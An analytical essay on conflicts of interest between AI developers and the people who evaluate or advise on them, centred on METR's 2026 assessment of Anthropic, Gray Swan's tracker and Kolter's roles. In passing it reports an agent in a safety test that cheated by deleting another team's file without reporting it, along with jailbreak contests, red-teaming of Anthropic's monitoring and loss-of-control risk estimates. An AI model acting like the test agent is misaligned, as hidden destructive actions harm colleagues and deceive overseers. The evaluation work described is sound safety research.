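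The same document disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was then a researcher at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, both advised Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, and shared a house with him. This unusually candid disclosure allowed readers of the OpenAI grant page to discount Open Philanthropy's praise of OpenAI.

Despite the disclosure, Karnofsky still held both roles. He had to look after OpenAI's interests as a director while deciding, as a grantmaker, whether to support OpenAI and whether to fund people who might criticise it. He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. His wife became Anthropic's president, so his household had a large interest in one developer while he helped to run the biggest funder of AI safety.

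A conflict-of-interest rule can remove a person from decisions about a particular grant, but it is much less effective for a leader who helps decide which problems an organisation considers important and whom it hires to investigate them. Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He therefore no longer chooses grants, and Coefficient Giving no longer has to manage the conflict of interest created by his marriage. However, some of his former colleagues now decide whether to fund organisations that assess Anthropic.

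His move may mean that he was favouring Anthropic all along, or that he had long believed a careful company at the frontier would reduce the danger, married someone who thought the same, and eventually went to work for one. His record of grants would look much the same in either case, so outsiders cannot use it to tell which explanation is right.

### When one person owes duties to two bodies

If a researcher at an assessor also sits on a developer's board, her duties can conflict. She has a duty of loyalty to the developer and must keep its secrets, but she also owes her readers an honest account of what she knows. For example, she may learn in a board meeting that the developer's new model failed a safety test, a week before her think tank publishes a report praising the developer's testing. Disclosing the failure would break her duty to the developer, but publishing the report unchanged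 would mislead its readers. Asking her colleagues to delay the report might itself reveal that something was wrong.

She can avoid the choice by recusing herself, which means not taking any part in the report. Her think tank then loses the help of the person who knows most about the company. Recusal may not be practical if the think tank is small or she runs it.

In 2023, Helen Toner was both a member of OpenAI's board, which she had joined in September 2021, and a researcher at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had founded with a $55 million grant. She had also worked at Open Philanthropy. That October, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say. It discussed costly signals, which are actions that would hurt someone who was not sincere. One example was Anthropic's decision to delay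 releasing its chatbot, Claude. The paper contrasted this with the rush among competitors that seemed to follow OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

In an email to colleagues reported by the New York Times, Sam Altman said he had reprimanded Helen Toner for a paper that could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He thought criticism from a board member carried particular weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She later said Altman had tried to get her off the board by telling other directors things that were untrue.

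Both of them had reasonable arguments. A company's opponents can quote a director's criticism as an admission, which is a good reason for directors to raise complaints in the boardroom. But OpenAI's directors at the time governed a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to protect the company's reputation, and CSET's research on AI companies would hardly be credible if one of those companies could veto unflattering passages.

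Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, recount that within weeks, on November 17, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees then threatened to leave, and on November 22 he returned with a new board that did not include Toner. Toner's paper was one of several sources of friction, so it would be wrong to say it caused either departure.

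Toner's double role did not keep her silent about OpenAI. She could instead have been biased against it, since the paper's comparison favoured Anthropic and she had professional ties to Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. There is no evidence that this influenced the paper, which relied on public facts. The episode may still have discouraged others, because a researcher offered a board seat after 2023 knew that an academic comparison could lead to a dispute with the chief executive.

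### Think-tank leaders on Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors. According to The Information, the Trust's special shares give it no economic stake in the company, and a large enough majority of ordinary shareholders can change the Trust's terms. At the time of the report, the Trust controlled one of five board seats and was due to control three.

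Leaders of several policy organisations have been trustees. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, and Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, were among the first in 2023. Matheny stepped down that December to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's institute. Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, followed in January 2026.

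Trustees have no share in the profits, so the main concern is their responsibility for the directors they choose. They are unlikely to welcome findings that those directors failed. Fontaine's think tank also publishes on subjects that directly affect Anthropic, such as the export of AI chips to China. It supported strict controls before he became a trustee, and Anthropic supports them too, so their agreement is not evidence of influence. Still, a reader who sees the same recommendation from both should not count it as two fully separate opinions.

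Matheny's resignation is the most informative of these facts. He knew both jobs, and either he or RAND judged that combining them could cause problems even with no money involved. RAND is large enough for its head to stay out of most reports, so it is harder to argue that the heads of smaller think tanks can safely do both. Those think tanks could reduce the problem by disclosing the post in every publication that concerns Anthropic or its competitors, and by having someone outside the chief executive's chain of command approve those publications.

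### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan's cheating tracker

In December 2026, one person's roles at two organisations affected a public ranking of AI models. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded the security company Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser. He already held that position when he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, as Bajwa reported for Reuters. He chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop the release of a model and had four members when O'Brien (2025) described it in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and may attend all meetings of the company's board as an observer. He would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release.

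On December 1, Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

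The results favoured OpenAI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these figures for some of the newest models, and lower is better in every column:

| Model | Developer | Cheated on tasks | Gave in to chemical-weapons requests | Gave in to biological-weapons requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

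A company whose co-founder helps oversee OpenAI's safety gave an OpenAI model the best score for not cheating. Kolter's committee also has the final say on releases, including that of an earlier Astra model in September, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. A good score for the Astra line therefore reflects well on the committee's decisions.

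Two findings count against favouritism. The seven models that cheated least came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company trying to help OpenAI would have little reason to make its main rival look good. Google's models also cheated at very different rates, from 8.0% of runs for Gemini 4 Neon to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A simple bias against Google would not produce such a spread, so the test is probably detecting real differences between models.

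Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing who made them. In the contest that ended on November 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3% of attempts against it succeeding. The contest measured resistance to attack, not cheating, but OpenAI's model came first even though Gray Swan's staff had less discretion than in a test they had written themselves.

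The remaining doubt is about the choice of scenarios and the definition of cheating. Counting the deletion of the shared file as cheating was a judgement, and a different set of 25 scenarios might have been harder for OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Gray Swan keeps the items private. This secrecy also makes Kolter's position more delicate. He has a duty to help OpenAI make its models safer, and he would have a duty to Gray Swan not to pass on anything he knew about the scenarios. Nothing suggests that he has passed anything on.

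Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the tracker. The most useful protection would be to keep Kolter from seeing the test items and unpublished results, and to let an independent evaluator rerun a sample of the scenarios in confidence. If the scores were similar, his OpenAI post would matter little to anyone using the table.

### Paul Christiano's two posts

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and Kolter's committee in September 2026, and kept his job at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself at the Center from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The foundation did not disclose his pay in the announcement. Recusal from all evaluations makes sense because an OpenAI director also has an interest in how the government judges Anthropic's and Google's models.

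Recusal from future decisions does not remove what someone already knows. Christiano had worked on evaluating frontier models for the government, which may have shown him rivals' confidential results, and he would still know them in an OpenAI meeting. Recusal also means that the government, which has kept him as an adviser, cannot draw on his rare experience of testing advanced models whenever it tests one.

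Christiano still criticises the AI industry publicly. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By mid-November he had raised the one-year figure to about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

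OpenAI has evidently tolerated more criticism from Christiano than Altman did from Toner. Its announcement praised Christiano as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But he criticises the whole industry, and he had held similar views for years before OpenAI chose him. A disagreement over a particular release would test OpenAI's tolerance more. Kolter's refusal to discuss the committee's past decisions suggests that the public might never hear about such a disagreement.

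### Dan Hendrycks and symbolic pay

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has tried not to profit from his outside roles. He became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no shares. In 2024 he agreed to advise Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, also for a dollar. He also co-founded Gray Swan. That year the center's political arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have required outside audits of advanced models, and critics pointed out that such a law could bring Gray Swan business. Hendrycks announced in July that he would give up his stake, and Gray Swan then listed him as an adviser.

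He answered the charge that he would profit from the bill by giving up his shares in Gray Swan. That doesn't prove he would have supported the bill without them, although he had warned about AI risks long before the company existed. Because his salaries are one dollar, he need not fear losing income, but an adviser may still value access to Musk and the chance to influence xAI, and could lose both by criticising the company.

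The center's director had advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so the center's November 2026 statement against Anthropic is weaker evidence of independence than the same statement from an organisation with no ties to any developer. The statement may still be sincere and correct. Equally harsh criticism of xAI would be stronger evidence of the center's independence.

### How far scarce expertise excuses these ties

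Defenders of shared staff usually argue that few people outside the developers understand the most advanced models. Much of that knowledge comes from training such models, which no university can afford. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would have to learn from published papers what staff at rival evaluators know from experience, and might miss tricks that an insider would recognise.

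Kolter's appointment gives the argument some support. In August 2024 he was the only AI researcher on OpenAI's board, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024), and most of the safety committee's members were company insiders. Without him the committee would have been less able to question the staff who reported to it. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, so he is unusually well placed to judge where it fails.

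The defence that expertise is scarce works best for people who have left a developer. They keep their knowledge even if they sell their shares. Scarcity is therefore a good reason to hire them, but it does little to justify letting them keep a financial interest in the developer. It also gives no reason to let an evaluator's staff negotiate for jobs with a company they are assessing.

The argument that experts are scarce works less well for interlocks. OpenAI's committee and Gray Swan may each need someone with Kolter's knowledge, but this does not mean that both need Kolter at the same time. Interlocks can even make the shortage worse. Because Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, the US government has lost his help with model evaluations, the very area where experts are scarce. A committee can also employ experts without putting them on the board. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told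 O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

The defence also does not cover every kind of post. Anthropic's trustees choose directors, which takes judgement about people and institutions more than skill in machine learning. Two of the first trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl, ran global health organisations, so Anthropic has found trustees whose employers do not publish assessments of AI companies. A think tank that studies export controls or liability law can also recruit from universities, courts and the civil service.

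The shortage varies even within technical work. Biologists can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, and security specialists can judge an attack on a computer network, without having trained a large model. Statisticians can check whether a test had enough runs to find a rare failure. Knowledge of how developers train and monitor their unreleased models is much harder to find outside those companies, and embedded evaluators need it most. One response is to put former insiders and people from other fields on the same team, and to give the final decision on disputed findings to someone who has never worked for the company and does not hope to work there.

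## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic, tie by tie

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but friendships, shared offices and at least one job negotiation connect the two organisations, and METR needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's evidence. METR still publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point.

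### What METR did and what it found

METR's work lasted from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews with employees of Anthropic, which employs thousands, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took about 28 person-weeks.

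*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying it had "unprecedented access to internal data". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

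Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to "well-specified" tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade, and METR was less sure about messier work. Much of the public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly that score rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9.

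| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later jump, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

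METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about the share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the training run.

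The other report was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold, a level of progress a company sets in advance as a sign that greater danger may be near.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was large but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested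 that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### Money

METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, plus a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

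METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It was previously open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. For comparison, Transluce received 38% of its revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic employees in 2025, which is below that limit. METR's short statement of its current ban does not mention former employees who have kept their shares.

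METR's donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy also support it. Other donors give to METR on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn finances that fund and was an early investor in Anthropic, so METR and Anthropic share at least one funder.

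The list names many donors but gives no amounts. METR could risk offending any of them if none supplied more than a tenth of the $71 million, but if one supplied half, the long list would make METR look less dependent on a single donor than it is. Without the amounts, readers also cannot tell how much the tie to Tallinn matters.

### Tokens, desks and control of the text

Several AI companies give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for use of their models. METR used Anthropic's tokens mainly for data analysis in this assessment, and it also uses free tokens from developers for its general research and engineering. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The tokens used to test Claude can be seen as part of the cost of the test, but those METR uses for everyday engineering are a subsidy.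 With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for that use.

By October 15, Anthropic had also brought six METR employees into its offices and given them company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The assessment ended two weeks later. People who share a workspace for months tend to become friendly, but an evaluator working in the building may also hear about problems that nobody would think to put in a file.

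Anthropic's influence over METR's wording changed during the autumn. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic had this role partly because the summary was for its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. It could still propose wording for METR's conclusions about its own model.

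For the November assessment, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information. These terms were better for readers, who could at least see where Anthropic had intervened.

### People

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Paul Christiano ran the center while he was an Anthropic trustee. He has since left both posts, so the connection is better evidence of how small the field was than of METR's present interests.

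Some of METR's staff, including Beth Barnes, used to work for AI developers. Bak-Coleman points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. The checklist METR filled in for that report did not mention his former job. A former OpenAI employee assessing Anthropic has a past tie to a competitor, which is as likely to make them harsh as lenient.

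In an earlier report, which Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Social ties are hard to limit because, although METR can reject a donation, it can't reasonably tell its researchers to end friendships, and moving offices wouldn't end them either.

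The most troubling tie was that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cites. METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about whether evaluators simultaneously worked for the company. That was accurate, because the evaluator was not yet an employee, and METR disclosed the talks anyway. But the case matches the pattern in the study of credit analysts, who inflated ratings of their future employers before they left.

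How much the talks matter depends on when they began and what the evaluator did. Someone who helped decide between "less than two" and "roughly two" had much more room to favour Anthropic than someone who tidied benchmark data. On a team equivalent to two and a half people, even one person may have had a large influence.

METR says its "highest priority" is that its assessments of companies are "accurate and impartial". Its policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose those that remain. The job talks were a clear problem under METR's own test, which is what a reasonable person would conclude. A reasonable outsider would want someone else to make the disputed judgements, though they would not assume that the evaluator was biased.

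### Gyges's case against METR

Seven weeks before the November reports, Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which argues that it is not. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candour, and directs much of the criticism at Amodei for likening embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

Gyges's argument begins with social ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, as would a firm whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under such rules, and challenges it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

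Gyges argues that refusing cash means little if METR accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces an indirect funding route from investors in Anthropic to METR. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient, and METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, in some of its early work. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money on, but admits having no proof. RAND and METR had also worked together on a project called Canary, so RAND had an ordinary reason to fund METR.

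Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees, and has no legal authority. Anthropic could remove it at any time, and METR's staff know that.

Some of this matches what METR had already written about itself. It had said that it did not audit AI models or provide meaningful oversight, and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation for others to use. It had also warned people not to assume that it officially oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm if it saw anything worrying. On staffing, it had argued that companies' reluctance to share information limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity did.

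The November assessment gives some support to both sides on that last point. With generous access, a small team answered one difficult question in eleven weeks. But it could not also have checked Anthropic's security and the behaviour of its models in that time, let alone watched the whole company.

Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, raised a different doubt about auditing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay that gave her own views and not METR's. She wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, replacing METR with an evaluator that had no ties would not produce the kind of check that a bank supervisor provides.

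Gyges's objection about authority also holds regardless of METR's ties, since an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic could still lose its access. The objections about friendship and money, by contrast, imply that METR's findings will be lenient towards the company.

### What the public disagreement shows

METR could have protected Anthropic without writing anything false. Its analysis of the index gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so it could have chosen a lower headline figure. It could also have described 1.97 as "just under two" and endorsed Anthropic's public risk report. Instead it said the report understated the acceleration. It said so less than two months after Amodei had called for slower progress, and shortly before the company's planned sale of shares.

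In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR better access than METR had expected. In March, a METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

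This record supports METR's independence in fact. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR cannot risk criticising Anthropic. It also weakens the argument that evaluators will soften their reports for fear of losing access, since in this case at least, METR kept its access in the summer after a critical review in the spring.

METR's criticism supports only a limited conclusion, though, because in the same review METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, which is the judgement that matters most for whether the company should carry on. A reader who suspects METR of leniency has more reason to trust its criticism than its reassurance.

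The disagreement was also narrower than it looked. Anthropic's private report had already accepted that the factor might exceed two, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR mainly objected that the public version was more confident than the evidence justified. Publishing that objection took some independence, but it did not require METR to overrule Anthropic's researchers.

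The finding embarrassed Anthropic, whose chief executive wanted the industry to slow down, but investors may be glad to hear that the company is improving its products twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the result was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The claim about the early-warning threshold is better evidence of METR's independence, because it is harder to see how Anthropic gained from it.

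METR may also be biased towards alarm. Its stated mission is to provide early warnings, and it raised part of its $71 million to track recursive self-improvement. A finding that AI now drives most of Anthropic's acceleration makes that work look more important. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic is therefore evidence against a bias in the company's favour, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards alarm. The report's wide ranges and caveats offer some reassurance.

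### What the redactions leave unconfirmed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. METR reported, without endorsing it, Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

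The reason given for the redactions is believable. A rival would learn a lot from knowing which methods had sped up Anthropic's training, and publishing them would conflict with a call to slow the industry down. The redactions also did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. They are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding something embarrassing.

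The redactions, however, remove the evidence outsiders would need to judge METR. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A friendship or a job offer can most easily influence a conclusion when the evidence is ambiguous. Two evaluators could have published almost the same report even if one weighed the redacted evidence fairly and arrived at a factor of two, while the other thought it pointed to three and persuaded itself to accept two to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

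METR reduced the problem as far as its terms allowed. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument they are missing. But METR wrote those descriptions itself, so they cannot settle doubts about its judgement.

Even the full text would leave some questions open. For its March review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could use its own measurements of the model as well as what Anthropic had shared. In the autumn it relied on Anthropic's scores for models it had not tried. If those scores were wrong, or if granting a request that Anthropic declined would have changed METR's conclusions, METR could have been entirely independent and still mistaken.

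Readers also can't tell from a single assessment what METR would have written without its ties, because nobody else examined the same evidence. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, with no staff in job talks and no friends at the company, read the unredacted report and publish only its own estimate of the acceleration. Competitors could make little use of that estimate. If it were close to two, METR's ties would be much less likely to explain its result, though both evaluators would still be relying on Anthropic's data.

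## Whether ties change findings and public trust

Researchers in other fields have compared the findings of assessors with and without ties. Nobody has yet done this for METR's assessment of Anthropic. Studies in those fields have also tested whether readers trust a finding less when they know who paid for it. This effect is separate from bias, because a tie may bias a report without making readers trust it less, or reduce trust in a report that is fair.

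### The Gujarat pollution audits

Some of the best evidence that payment can change findings comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

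*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not choose a lenient one, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also sent staff from independent engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

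Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the usual system and about 5% under the new one.

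The audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings reduces that estimate by almost half, though Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine. Plants had good reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment.

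The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much of the false reporting came from letting plants choose and pay their auditors. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. Some of the changes might also fail alone. A plant that chooses its auditor can still look for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays the fee. Higher pay might not stop an auditor from taking a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements.

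### Industry sponsorship in medicine

In medicine, most of the evidence comes from comparing existing studies by who sponsored them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The ratios below compare how often industry-sponsored studies and other studies favoured the product.

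| What favoured the product | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether it works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The interval for harms is so wide that industry studies could have been either more or less favourable than the others.

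These pooled ratios do not measure how much sponsorship changed the results, because they cannot separate the possible explanations. If a company pays for trials mainly when it already expects the drug to work, its trials would succeed more often even if everyone involved was impartial. The company may also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave disappointing trials unpublished, and either practice would mislead doctors.

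Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks could not explain. A possible sign of this bias is that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). A company's skill at picking promising drugs would not explain that difference, though the figure rests on only six papers.

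More recent work shows the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of trials funded by both industry and other sources.

Research without industry money is not a perfectly neutral standard, though. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, estimated larger benefits when they had no industry sponsor. Academics may have their own reasons to want a striking result. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that chance could only just explain.

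Think tanks mostly review other people's research, so reviews may be a closer comparison for them than drug trials. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect body weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or disclosed no funding. Because there were so few sponsored reviews, their true likelihood of a favourable result could be anywhere from about 2 to 127 times that of the others.

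### Bias that auditors do not notice

A Gujarat auditor who reported measurements that nobody had taken must have known the report was false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such deliberate corruption is probably the exception among professionals and that unconscious bias is far more common. People who want a particular conclusion pay more attention to evidence for it and look harder for flaws in evidence against it, while believing they are being fair.

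Moore and colleagues called the gradual build-up of such pressures "moral seduction". They imagined an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting the first decision was a mistake, so the auditor lets that pass too. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two of them are hiding it together.

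If bias works like this, there may never be a memo or email that proves it. At US hearings in 2000, accounting firms and their lobbyists said there was no evidence that selling consulting services to a client had tainted a single audit. Moore and his co-authors replied that proving bias in one audit would be nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused one person's lung cancer. Defenders of AI evaluators set a similar standard of proof when they ask critics to name a specific bad decision.

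An accusation of unconscious bias is weak on its own, because a critic could make it against anyone without pointing to any trace of the bias. It needs evidence from many cases, such as the studies of credit analysts, just as the link between smoking and cancer is convincing because smokers as a group get the disease more often. The evidence on auditors was mixed. Some researchers had found that large consulting fees biased audits, but others disputed this, and there was only indirect evidence that the fear of losing a client lowers the quality of audits.

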